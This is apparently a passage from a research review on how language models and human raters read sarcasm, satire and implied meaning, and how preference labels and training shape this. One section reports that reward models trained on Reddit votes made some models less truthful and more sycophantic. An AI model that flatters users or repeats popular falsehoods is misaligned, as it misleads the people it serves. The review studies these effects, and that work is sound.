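This does not show that Gemma understands satire better than GPT-6 does, because Smădu and colleagues did not train the OpenAI models, which might have gained just as much. The 391 sentences are also variants of only 50 originals, so a model that misjudged one original could lose points on each of its variants. Because the training and test labels came from the same collection, Gemma may have learned the raters' habits or the style of particular websites along with satire.

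Mixing languages lowered GPT-6 Luna's score on the full test set only slightly, from 68.1 on the original Romanian to 67.0 on the mixed sentences, so it was not the main obstacle. Many sentences contain too little to judge by. One satirical sentence says only that somebody is contemplative, while another reports that "an excavator fell into the magma", which is absurd enough for anyone to notice. The dataset also replaces names with tags, so readers cannot recognise a politician by name. Human readers have not been scored on these sentences, and they might not do much better than the models.

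The weaker models mostly erred in the opposite direction from those in ContentBench. Gemma 3 27B recognised 97% of Haman's hard sarcasm but wrongly called 76% of the regular Romanian sentences satirical, and up to 98% after random words were translated. Its score of 36.1 on the 391 checked sentences is about what it would have got by always answering "satire". RoLlama, a version of Llama adapted to Romanian, did worse when asked to reason step by step, because it began to treat everyday colloquial expressions as satire.

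The choice of labels may have contributed. Models had to call each sentence either "satire" or "factual", and an exclamation such as "we are not made of iron either!" doesn't fit "factual" well. In ContentBench, a model that was unsure about an enthusiastic post could label it sincere praise. The direction of a model's errors on one labelling task is therefore a poor guide to their direction on another.

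False alarms would matter more in ordinary text, where satire is rarer. GPT-5 mini, one of the better models, wrongly labeled 26% to 30% of the regular mixed sentences as satirical. If ten sentences in a hundred were satirical, it would raise about 25 false alarms and find at most ten satirical sentences.

### The same words in a different scene

A model might do well on sarcasm by learning what sarcastic posts usually look like. Researchers can test whether models use context by keeping the words the same and changing the situation. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does this with questions. In one item, a timid guest asks a host who is sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model must choose what the guest is implying from five options, including a request to close the window, an offer to turn on the heater, and a literal question about whether the host is cold.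 Each wrong answer would suit the same question in a different scene.

GPT-4o wrote most of the questions and all of the scenes, with a meaning for each. Arai and Ren kept the items on which at least four of five human raters agreed. On the 400 hardest items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the raters' answer 67% of the time, compared with about 62% for GPT-5, 45% for GPT-5 Nano, and 88% for people. A model that understood each question the same way in every scene would score far lower than o3, so the models clearly use context.

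The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. If the human figure comes from the same raters whose votes set the correct answers, it could not have been lower than 80%, because at least four of five had to agree. The models were also tested on items chosen partly because models and people disagreed about them. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%, although it had an advantage because it wrote the scenes.

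Many of the models' errors came from inferring too much. A confident older sibling asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another scene, a parent who had earlier refused to turn up a child's music asks with a sheepish expression whether the child could turn the volume down. People took this as a request, but a model took it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Arai and Ren do not report how common such errors were, so their examples can't show whether reading too much into a question is now a bigger problem than taking it literally.

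Instructions again helped, but mainly for small models. Arai and Ren told models to avoid inferences that the scene did not support, to interpret the speaker charitably, or to consider the question, the scene and the speaker's intention in that order. These prompts raised GPT-5 Nano's score on the full set from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini's from 71% to 81%. The step-by-step prompt helped most. Larger models gained little or nothing.

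The scenes also show a risk of using synthetic test data. In an ordinary sample, people chose the meaning GPT-4o had written for a scene 81% of the time and read the scene differently the rest of the time. A test that treated GPT-4o's meanings as correct would have penalised models for agreeing with people in those cases.

### When is a model the better rater?

A model can remove literal-reading bias if it can see the evidence against the literal meaning and is capable enough to use it. Sarcastic praise for a weak study provides that evidence, and by late 2025 several cheap models were capable enough to use it. Such models could also help where people lack time or general knowledge. The Indian linguists in an earlier section had to search online for Terri Schiavo's story to understand a sarcastic forum post, whereas a large model has probably seen it in training. A model is much less likely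 to know local facts, such as that the only building on Mill Road is a prison.

An AI rater that often misreads sarcasm would produce far worse labels than people do. Suppose GPT-4o-mini supplied preference labels for sarcastic messages and misread them as often as it misread Haman's hard posts. About 74% of the labels would then favour the literal reply, and the formula from the previous section gives the apology a reward gap of log(0.26 / 0.74) ≈ −1.05. With people who missed 30% of the sarcasm, as in *iSarcasm*, the gap was +0.85. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Haman chose posts that an older model had misread, while the tweets in *iSarcasm* were not filtered this way. Recognising sarcasm when asked is also easier than allowing for it unprompted while comparing two replies.

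Adding more model raters may not help. Running one model repeatedly mostly repeats its mistakes, and different models often share them. Since 47 of the 59 models took the post about participant 12 as sincere praise, a majority vote among them would have mislabeled it. Haman's three stronger judges got it right, so choosing better raters helped more than adding weaker ones would have.

Models can also learn the biases of the people who label their training data. Training on human labels raised Gemma's score on Romanian satire by almost 11 points, but if the raters had missed certain jokes, Gemma would have learned to miss them too. Its score would still have risen, because the test labels would have the same gaps.

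A model also cannot recover context that nobody gives it, such as whether a user wanted the file that an assistant deleted. A developer can easily give a model the whole conversation, while a person needs time to read it, and the results from *DRInQ* suggest that models will make some use of it. They may also infer too much from it. A rater that takes a sibling's offer of help as an insult could mislabel other kind remarks the same way, and preference training on those labels would teach an assistant to apologise to people who were sincerely thanking it.

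## Does preference training improve a model's grasp of implied meaning?

Preference training should help a model with sarcasm if most of its raters understood the sarcasm, and harm it if most of them did not. No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying the raters. But researchers have tested models on several kinds of implied meaning before and after preference training, and they mostly find that the training helps. It is less clear whether the training gives a model a new ability or gets it to use one it learned in pretraining.

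### The kind of fine-tuning

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he answers, "I have to work." The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of the exchange and "which means yes" to another, and checked which copy the model assigned a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86%.

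| Training | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | GPT-3 and seven others | 51–61% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue | BlenderBot | 53% |
| Fine-tuning with one instruction for each dataset | T0, Flan-T5 | 56–61% |
| Fine-tuning with a separate instruction for each example | Five OpenAI models, including GPT-4 | 71–82% |
| Fine-tuning with a separate instruction for each example | Cohere's Command | 60% |

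Ruis and colleagues concluded that the kind of fine-tuning (any further training after pretraining) matters a great deal, and that fine-tuning on separate instructions works best. Their comparison cannot show whether preference training was responsible for the successful models' results, because OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained those models or how large they are. Yu and colleagues note that it is also unclear at what stage human feedback was used.

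Base models, which have only been through pretraining, have improved since then. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test, three OLMo-2 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, about as well as most of the OpenAI models had. Even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 64%, compared with 58% for GPT-3, which is almost 300 times larger. The exchanges have been public for years, so newer models may have been pretrained on them, which could explain some of the improvement. Still, a model evidently does not need fine-tuning to do much better than chance.

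### The same models before and after

Yu and colleagues built a test called AltPrag to separate the effects of each training stage. They ran it on public versions of six models after pretraining, after supervised training on example replies, and after direct preference optimisation. They also tested four Qwen3 base models. Their total of 22 models counts each version separately.

Each item contains a short dialogue and two replies that give the same answer in different ways. For example, one colleague asks another on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" The reply could be "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain what the speaker intends by one of the replies and why they might choose it over the other. GPT-4.1 then compared explanations from two stages of the same model and chose the one that better captured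 the speaker's intent.

| Model | Supervised beats base | Preference-trained beats supervised | Preference-trained beats base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The preference-trained version won every comparison. Supervised training helped five of the six models, but the supervised OLMo-2-32B lost to its base version. A large base model may already explain replies better than the examples it is trained to imitate, although supervised training did help the much larger Llama model.

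GPT-4.1 also scored the explanations out of ten against reference answers. Unlike a win rate, these scores show how much better the winner was. Preference-trained models generally scored 8 or more, compared with about 6 for the smaller base models, so the improvement was substantial by this measure.

The test depends heavily on OpenAI's models, however. GPT-4o wrote all the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked these and kept the 650 of 1,298 items that all three approved. Swapping the order of the replies doubled these to 1,300 test items. GPT-4.1 was the judge, so a model might do well partly by explaining things the way OpenAI's models do. To check GPT-4.1's choices, two trained raters compared 50 pairs of explanations for each combination of stages. They agreed with GPT-4.1 at kappas between 0.56 and 0.73, so its choices did not reflect only its own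 biases.

People can share a judge's liking for polished prose, though. Preference training teaches models to write clear and complete answers, whereas a base model might understand the joke about Fridays but explain it badly. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give a reason for each win, and the most common reason was that the explanation identified the speaker's goal. But the only other options were rhetorical skill and social awareness, so GPT-4.1 could not answer that the winning explanation was better written.

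Ruis and colleagues' exchanges avoid this problem because they have yes-or-no answers, but Yu and colleagues report results on them only for base models. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the finished version of Qwen3-8B scored 80% on the same exchanges. The largest Qwen3 base model that Yu and colleagues tried, with half as many parameters, scored 69.5%. The finished model was larger and could reason before answering, so preference training cannot account for the whole difference. But the gap suggests that training after pretraining improves more than a model's prose.

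### Training aimed at implied meaning

General preference data may contain few examples of irony or hints, so several groups have trained models on implied meaning directly. In 2024, Shengguang Wu and colleagues did this with preference training in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*. Their most successful version trained only a model's deeper layers, using SocialIQA, a dataset of human-labelled questions about social situations. According to *Understand the Implication*, Wu's group found that preference training worked better than supervised training on the same kind of labels. Yu and colleagues add that it barely reduced the models' general performance.

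Park and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit on newer models. They tried the method on two finished Qwen3 models and tested them on PragMega, a set of multiple-choice questions about irony, indirect requests, metaphor and similar language. Accuracy fell from 73% to 67% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 82% to 78% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Judging by the percentages, there were only 169 questions, so the first drop is ten questions and could be partly chance. Park and colleagues also had to adapt the method to models that reason before they answer, so this is an imperfect test of the original.

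*Understand the Implication* (2025) added reasoning to the labels. Its dataset has about 66,000 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. For each one, GPT-4o-mini explained why the correct interpretation fit. When the researchers asked it to defend the wrong interpretation, it usually defended the correct one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates that imitate human misunderstandings. The researchers then trained small models, with one to two billion parameters, on either the labels alone or the labels with reasoning. Adding reasoning raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and by 16 points on tasks the models had not trained on, such as working out what a speaker takes for granted.

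Preference training beat supervised training when the training data contained only labels, in line with Wu and colleagues' finding. Supervised training usually did better when the data also included reasoning. The researchers suggest that preference training teaches a model to avoid rejected answers more than to produce preferred ones. The templates may have made this worse, since a model could learn to recognise 50 stock misunderstandings without getting better at understanding people.

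This method also did little for larger models. When Park and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 80% to 83% on Ruis and colleagues' exchanges, but the training data was partly built from those exchanges. On PragMega, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 73% to 70%, and the larger model's barely changed. A one-billion-parameter model can learn a lot from GPT-4o-mini's explanations, but a model that already interprets most remarks correctly may gain little from them.

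### Training without human labels

Park and colleagues' own method, PragReST, uses neither human labels nor a stronger model. For the larger Qwen3 model, it worked as follows.

1. The model wrote 6,000 short scenes, each with a question about what someone meant and the correct answer. It then judged their quality and kept the better half.
2. It answered its own questions with an extra instruction to compare what the speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. The researchers kept 2,816 responses that the model judged correct.
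3. The model trained on nearly all of these responses without the extra instruction, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that the model judged to match the ones it had written in the first step.

The comparison in the second step is close to the reasoning in the Rational Speech Act framework. If Barb wanted to say she was going to the party, "yes" would have been easier than "I have to work," so she probably means something else.

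| Test | Finished Qwen3-14B | After PragReST with a general instruction | After PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ruis and colleagues' exchanges | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The average gain was 5.5 points, and the smaller Qwen3 model gained 5.4. More than half of the larger model's gain came from MetoQA, which tests metonymy, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich". Metonymy is non-literal but has little to do with irony. In the control (third column), the model reasoned about implied meaning without comparing alternatives and gained 3.0 points, so practice alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. When Park and colleagues repeated the full training three times, the average gain was 4.9 points.

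GPT-4.1-mini labelled the wrong answers on PragMega by type. Errors from taking words too literally fell from 30 to 15, and failures to see what the speaker was trying to do fell from 40 to 22. Errors from inferring too much did not fall. This fits the method, which trains a model to look for other meanings but not to check whether the scene supports them.

The process relies on the model judging its own answers. Its judgements matched the human consensus on 80% of 100 examples. The questions may have been easier to judge than real conversation, since the model invented the speakers and decided what they meant.

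Human labels may still help models recognise sarcasm. *Sarcasm-R1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct labels and for good reasoning about a text's language, context and emotion. GPT-4o wrote pairs of explanations, one good and one deliberately flawed, and three reward models learned to recognise the better one. On the *iSarcasm* tweets, whose writers had labelled them, accuracy reached 85%, compared with about 70% for two models of seven to eight billion parameters without this training.

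Since 78% of the tweets in this version of the dataset are sincere, the F-score averaged over sarcastic and sincere tweets is more informative. It rose from about 0.56 to 0.72, while ordinary supervised training reached only 0.61 to 0.62. The model had trained on other tweets from the same collection, so it may have learned how those contributors express sarcasm, just as Gemma may have learned the habits of particular satirical websites.

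### Learning from Reddit votes

Votes on social media are a much cheaper source of human feedback, and they come from people who have seen the conversation and often know the community. Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The reward model predicted this correctly for 71% of new comments. Scott and Roberts then used it to train six base models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, once on ordinary chat and once on Reddit conversations.

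The researchers expected the models to get better at recognising humour, since a good joke tends to win votes. Scores rose for all six models, but only from 0.49–0.51 to 0.50–0.53 after training on ordinary chat. The highest score after training on Reddit conversations was 0.535. These improvements are statistically significant, but guessing whether a text is a joke would score about 0.50, so the models could hardly recognise jokes before or after training.

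The side effects were larger. After training on ordinary chat, all six models became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Their general knowledge barely declined, so they probably had not just forgotten facts. Scott and Roberts conclude that votes reward comments that are popular but wrong. They describe the loss of truthfulness as consistent across all conditions, but in their own results, three of the six models improved on the same test after training on Reddit conversations. The test's scores are not percentages of correct answers, so it is hard to say how much less truthful the other models became.

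Scott and Roberts then gave a second reward model extra information about each comment, including the forum and the time of posting. It predicted votes better than the first, with an F-score of 0.75 instead of 0.72. But Falcon-1B, one of the two models they trained with it, did worse than when trained with the first reward model.

| Falcon-1B | Before training | Reward model without extra information | Reward model with extra information |
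|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |

Their explanation is that the better predictor learned which forums and times attract votes, which does not help it judge a reply in an ordinary chat. This is plausible, but the other model, Pythia-1B, does not fit the pattern well. Its humour score hardly moved, and the reward model with extra information made it slightly less toxic and sycophantic than the one without it did. Even so, developers take a risk if they choose a reward model only because it predicts raters' choices well.

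### Describing the theory in a prompt

If a model can already infer implied meaning, the right instructions might bring out that ability without training. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tried this with 520 PragMega questions. They gave models a short summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory and told them to reason accordingly.

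Every model did better when given the summary of Grice than when told to think step by step or to give only the answer. The gains over the better of these two instructions ranged from 3.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B to 9.6 for Microsoft's phi-4. Scores on irony improved most, and GPT-4o's rose from below the human score to about level with it. The gains are similar in size to PragReST's on PragMega, which were 7.1 points for the smaller Qwen3 model and 4.1 for the larger one. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different models and different selections of questions.

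Sato and colleagues also tested other prompts, since a long, learned-looking prompt might help regardless of its content. Telling models to reason according to graph theory or a theory of syntax tended to lower their scores. The researchers also made up a theory in which the meaning of a remark depends mainly on the physical distance between speaker and listener. None of these prompts did better than the summaries of the real theories.

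Naming a real theory without describing it raised larger models' scores by about 1 to 3 points. Sato and colleagues suggest that the name may help a model draw on what it learned about the theory in training. But naming the made-up distance theory often worked better than naming a real one, so a small gain from a name is weak evidence for that explanation.

The summaries may also have helped simply by giving a strong hint about the answers to PragMega questions, since readers of Grice's theory learn to expect people to mean more than they say. A person who took the test after a lecture on Grice would probably choose fewer literal answers too. That would still support the idea that the model already had the ability, because a hint to look for an implied meaning would not help a model that could not find one.

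For some questions, no prompt led to the intended answer. GPT-4o, for example, never chose it for the question about the teacher who calls a weak pupil "really sharp". Sato and colleagues think that people might also find this question difficult, and that it may need more context.

### Do people prefer replies to what they implied?

Raters can only teach a model to respond to implied meaning if they prefer the replies that do so. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages in which a user hints at wanting information, hints at wanting advice, or expresses a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" hints that the user wants help. Five models answered each message twice, once with its type given and once without.

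In the main experiment, 84 people rated replies one at a time on five-point scales. Replies from the informed models scored higher for relevance and quality. Relevance rose by about 0.25 points and quality by 0.40 for messages that hinted at wanting advice, and by 0.36 and 0.33 for expressions of feeling. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for hints at wanting information, perhaps because a model that takes such a message literally will often give the information anyway.

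In a follow-up, 29 people saw the two replies side by side and chose the informed model's reply 67.6% of the time. This figure overstates how often people would prefer such replies in general, because Hota and Jokinen used only ten pairs, all drawn from those whose earlier ratings had differed by more than two points.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 67.6% preference for the reply to the implied meaning corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.676 / 0.324) ≈ 0.74 in that reply's favour. Even a much weaker preference would train a model toward such replies. But implied meaning is much easier to recognise in a message about a slow laptop than in deadpan sarcasm, and a rater who misses it has no reason to prefer a reply to it. The researchers also told the models what kind of intention the user had, so the models did not have to work it out.

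### New ability or better use of an old one?

If fine-tuning only teaches a model to use an ability it already has, a base model should catch up once the prompt shows what the task requires. In Ruis and colleagues' test, GPT-3's score rose from 58% to 69% when the prompt contained five solved examples. Most of the fine-tuned OpenAI models scored 71% to 72% without examples, so the five examples closed most of the gap.

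Cohere's models are a fairer comparison because the base and fine-tuned versions are the same size, and they give a different result. Without examples, the base version scored 59% and the fine-tuned one 60%, so fine-tuning seemed to make almost no difference. With five examples, they scored 65% and 75%. Fine-tuning had apparently improved the model's ability to learn from the examples, beyond changing its default behavior. But this may be a general skill at following demonstrations that isn't specific to implied meaning.

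PragReST is the best evidence that larger models already have much of the ability to understand implied meaning, because the model itself generated all the training material. This evidence is not conclusive, since practice can also create skill, as when a chess program becomes far stronger by playing against itself. The small models in *Understand the Implication* more likely gained a new ability, because they learned from explanations written by a much more capable model.

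Pretraining probably supplies most of the ability in all but the smallest models. Preference training seems to make models more likely to look for an implied meaning and better at putting it into words. If so, raters who take sarcasm literally would mainly weaken a model's tendency to act on what users mean. Nearly all the tests in this section would miss this change because they ask models to interpret a remark instead of replying to it. The change should also be easier to reverse than a lost ability, since the model would only have to learn when to use a skill it already has.

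## Which changes to labelling capture what speakers mean?

If a model can already interpret most sarcasm when asked, its training labels mainly need to teach it when to look for sarcasm. Developers can improve those labels by asking different people, giving them more context, or combining their answers differently. Which change helps depends on whether the label should record what the author meant, how readers took the text, or whether the text breaks the guidelines. A single sarcastic post can need a different label for each purpose.

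### What should the label record?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, raters try to judge as the developers would, so the developers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the evidence model, raters tell the developers something they did not know, about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how a system should behave, much like a legislature, whether or not its decision matches an independent standard.

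Coyne's models fit the different things a label can record, although he does not discuss irony. Each one affects how the label should be collected.

| What the label records | Coyne's model | Whom to choose as raters | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author meant | Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Usually a single answer |
| How readers took the text | Evidence about a community | A representative sample | The share who gave each answer |
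| Whether the text breaks the guidelines | Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Usually a single answer |
| What a system should be allowed to say | Authority | A random, representative sample | Often the majority's answer, though this is open to argument |

The advice in the first row can fail for subtle sarcasm. Coyne draws on Condorcet's jury theorem to defend a single answer to factual questions, but the theorem supports a majority's answer only if its members judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. He also accepts agreement between raters as a check on factual labels, although raters who share a misreading also agree. The writer's own account of what they meant is a better check, where one is available.

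Many instructions do not tell raters which role they have. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request for the company's view of harm, the community's view or their own, and he thinks such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that developers need to know what preference labels measure before they decide how to combine them.

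Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into separate parts and collecting each from suitable raters with suitable instructions. For a safety label, raters could first answer "What is the writer implying, and about whom?" and then say whether the guidelines prohibit it. Their answers would show whether a rater who approved "You're so articulate for someone from that part of town" had missed the insult or thought it too mild to prohibit. Answering two questions takes longer than answering one, and Coyne concedes that separate pipelines need more computing power. He also leaves open how developers should weigh the parts when they conflict.

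Coyne may draw the lines between the models too sharply, though. OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, which fits the extension model. It also tested them on flagging sensitive speech and asked how well they could identify such speech about different groups. Coyne considers this inconsistent because it treats the raters as independent sources of knowledge. But a rater has to recognise a veiled insult before applying anyone's guidelines to it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes this step in preference labelling, where a rater has to interpret the user's message and its context before matching them to any principle.

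### Asking the author

People who make sarcastic remarks usually want to be understood and have little reason to lie about what they meant afterwards, so *iSarcasm* could rely on people's labels for their own tweets, although checking them was slow. An assistant is in a better position because the user is still in the conversation. A user who types "Wonderful, you deleted my file again" can say whether they want the file back, and may well do so without being asked. Asking after every compliment would be tiresome, so an assistant should ask only when the literal and sarcastic readings call for different replies.

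The same method fails for veiled insults, because speakers word them to be deniable. The person who called a colleague articulate "for someone from that part of town" will probably say it was a compliment, and a label based on that answer would record the denial. Some speakers would even be sincere, since people can make such comparisons without noticing what they imply. Speakers' own labels for veiled insults would therefore lean towards the literal reading even more than labels from strangers.

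People who quote a hateful claim to condemn it want readers to know that, but people who meant the claim can also say they were condemning it to get a post restored. After the Oversight Board's decision on the "two buttons" meme, Meta nevertheless agreed to let users explain themselves when they appeal. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, the option reached Facebook in August 2023 and Instagram in November 2023, and covers appeals under any of the company's rules.

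The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that Meta received more than seven million appeals in February 2024 over posts it had removed as hate speech. Eight in ten of the people appealing added context. Of these, one in five said they had wanted "to raise awareness", and one in three chose "it was a joke", which amounts to nearly two million appeals.

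These numbers show that people want to explain themselves, but they don't measure whether the explanations are true or whether reviewers believed them. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits the option with limiting the wrongful removal of satire. Neither of the Board's reports gives the number of posts Meta restored because of the added context. To find out, Meta could hide the explanations from reviewers in a random share of appeals and compare the decisions. People who know the background could then check the posts that only one group restored.

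The value of "it was a joke" as evidence depends on how often people say it when they were not joking. Suppose 80% of users who were joking choose this answer, and so do 40% of those who were not. The answer then doubles the odds that a post was a joke. If word spreads that it gets posts restored, more users who were not joking will choose it, until their rate approaches 80% and the answer becomes worthless. A written explanation is harder to fake because it has to fit the post. For example, the user who posted the "two buttons" meme could have pointed out that the two statements contradict each other.

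Authors also explain their posts only when they appeal against Meta's removal of them, so their explanations could help correct labels that wrongly mark a post as hateful, but not labels that wrongly mark one as harmless. Users can appeal against a decision to leave a post up, but then the explanation comes from someone who objects to the post, not its author.

### Showing the conversation and choosing the raters

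When the author is unavailable or has a motive to lie, developers can give raters more of what the author's audience knew. Raters for MultiPICo, the nine-language irony collection, saw each reply together with the post it answered. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, one user writes "Oh dear" and another replies, "It's ok, wine has fixed everything". All three raters called the reply ironic, but they could not see what had gone wrong, which an earlier message presumably explained.

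Showing raters the previous message does not make them agree. In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) gave raters replies from a debating forum along with the posts they answered. Agreement (alpha) was only 0.23 in the original round of labelling and 0.39 in a later round with more raters and some deliberately clear cases. Showing the whole thread might help, but developers would have to pay raters for the time to read it. More context might also do little to help outsiders, since in *ModelCitizens* it reduced their agreement with insiders for most groups.

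Some raters therefore need specialised knowledge, which goes out of date. The Oversight Board's paper on automation mentions anti-vaccine Facebook groups that called themselves "dinner parties" and sex workers referred to as "accountants". In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. It asked Meta to keep the training data for its automated moderation current and appropriate to each region. Doing so requires raters who know the region's current slang.

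Nationality and group membership, which developers usually use to find raters with such knowledge, are rough guides. *LeWiDi-2025* reports on a competition in which teams predicted how individual raters would label texts. The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, did benefit from information about nationality and ethnicity. The competition measured how predictable raters were, not whether they understood the author, but its results suggest that raters' earlier labels are a better guide to how they read than their age or nationality.

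A direct test of background knowledge would use texts whose meaning the author or a well-informed local has confirmed. It would also need sincere texts, because otherwise a rater who suspected irony everywhere would get full marks. Swanson and colleagues included 200 posts that earlier raters had labelled, and most raters in the study matched about two thirds of those labels. But a rater who recognised irony that the earlier raters had missed would have been marked wrong.

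Well-informed raters are also no help if they think that hints do not count, so after the Knin cartoon the Board wanted Meta to tell its reviewers that hints do count.

### Degrees of doubt and trigger words

A yes-or-no label doesn't record how sure the rater was. Suppose seven raters each think there is a 40% chance that a remark is sarcastic. All seven will label it "not sarcastic", so the dataset will show unanimous agreement even though every rater was unsure. If they had recorded a likelihood instead, the average would be 40%.

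Rating scales are easy to add, but their wording matters. In Jang and Frassinelli's collection of sarcastic replies, observers rated each reply from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic). In one scenario, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four observers rated this answer 1, 3, 1 and 2. The 3 could mean that the observer was certain the answer was mildly sarcastic, or that they suspected it was strongly sarcastic. A rater who is confident that a remark is gently teasing needs two scales, one to record a low degree of sarcasm and another to record a high likelihood of it.

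Researchers also often throw the extra information away. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) counts ratings of 4 or more in this collection as sarcastic and the rest as not sarcastic, which makes the four observers of "hi" unanimous. This may suit a comparison with yes-or-no datasets, but it brings back the problem the scale was meant to solve. Keeping the scale is also difficult, because one rater's 3 may be another's 4.

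Raters can also mark the trigger words, the ones that led them to their reading. If a rater labels the post about the uncle as harmful and marks only "immigrants are born thieves", the rater has evidently reacted to the quoted claim and overlooked "disgusting lie". A rater who marks "for someone" in the remark about the articulate colleague has noticed the comparison. Marking a few words takes less time than writing an explanation, and a developer can search the marks for patterns.

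This helps least with deadpan remarks, because the clue that they aren't meant literally is outside the remark. For "Lovely weather", the clue is the storm. Raters would need a way to mark something earlier in the conversation, or to name a fact they relied on, such as the prison on Mill Road.

Some indirect evidence suggests that raters' reasons are worth collecting. In two of the four datasets in the *LeWiDi-2025* competition, raters explained each label in a sentence or so, and the three systems that best predicted individual raters' labels on those datasets all used the explanations. One dataset asked whether two questions meant the same thing and the other whether one statement followed from another, so neither tested irony. The same four people explained their labels throughout. The results suggest that explanations help a system learn how a particular person judges, but they do not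 show that explanations help it recover what an author meant.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also change what they do with the labels they already collect. The two best-known perspectivist irony datasets, EPIC and MultiPICo, keep every rater's answer. EPIC has 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit, according to *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025). Its 74 raters, about 15 from each of Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States, labelled roughly 200 pairs apiece. MultiPICo is larger, with 18,778 pairs in 25 varieties of nine languages and about five labels per pair, according to *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025).

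*Perspectives in Play* reports that, by majority vote, 761 of EPIC's replies are ironic and 2,228 are not. At least one rater disagreed with the majority on about two thirds of the replies. Keeping each rater's label preserves these disagreements, which can't be recovered from the majority label, and still lets a developer calculate the majority later. Storing the extra labels costs almost nothing, so the main expense is paying five people to label a text instead of one.

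Five labels give only a rough idea of how a population would read a text. If 30% of readers would see irony in a reply, there is a 17% chance that nobody on a random panel of five will see it and a 16% chance that a majority will.

The *LeWiDi-2025* competition tested how well systems can predict such disagreement. For each text, teams predicted the share of raters who would choose each label, each rater's choice, or both. On MultiPICo, the best system's estimate of the share who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with about 26 for a baseline that predicted the same common split for every reply.

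Individual raters were even harder to predict. The winning system got 29% of their irony labels wrong, compared with 32% for a baseline that always chose the more common label, "not ironic". No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Predictions on the sarcasm scale beat their baseline by more, with an average error of 16% of the scale's length compared with 24%. All the raters in the tests had also supplied training data, so the competition did not test how well a system would predict a new rater's reading.

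If a label is supposed to record how readers took a text, it should keep the share who saw irony, but that share isn't enough to establish what the author meant. A 30% share might come from readers who know the author's home town and got the joke, or from readers who tend to suspect sarcasm everywhere.

### When should a minority win?

Swanson and colleagues studied this choice, drawing on 10,003 forum replies that five to seven raters had labelled for sarcasm. In earlier work, two of the researchers had counted a reply as sarcastic if at least two raters said so, assuming that some people are better than others at recognising sarcasm. The new study collected 25 more labels for each of 600 replies, 400 of which were ambiguous.

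It compared four ways of combining the labels.

- Simple majority voting counts every rater equally.
- Kappa weighting gives more weight to raters who tend to agree with the others.
- Karger's algorithm estimates the reliability of raters and the labels of texts in turn, using each to correct the other.
- The EM (expectation-maximisation) method estimates each rater's error rates together with the most probable true labels.

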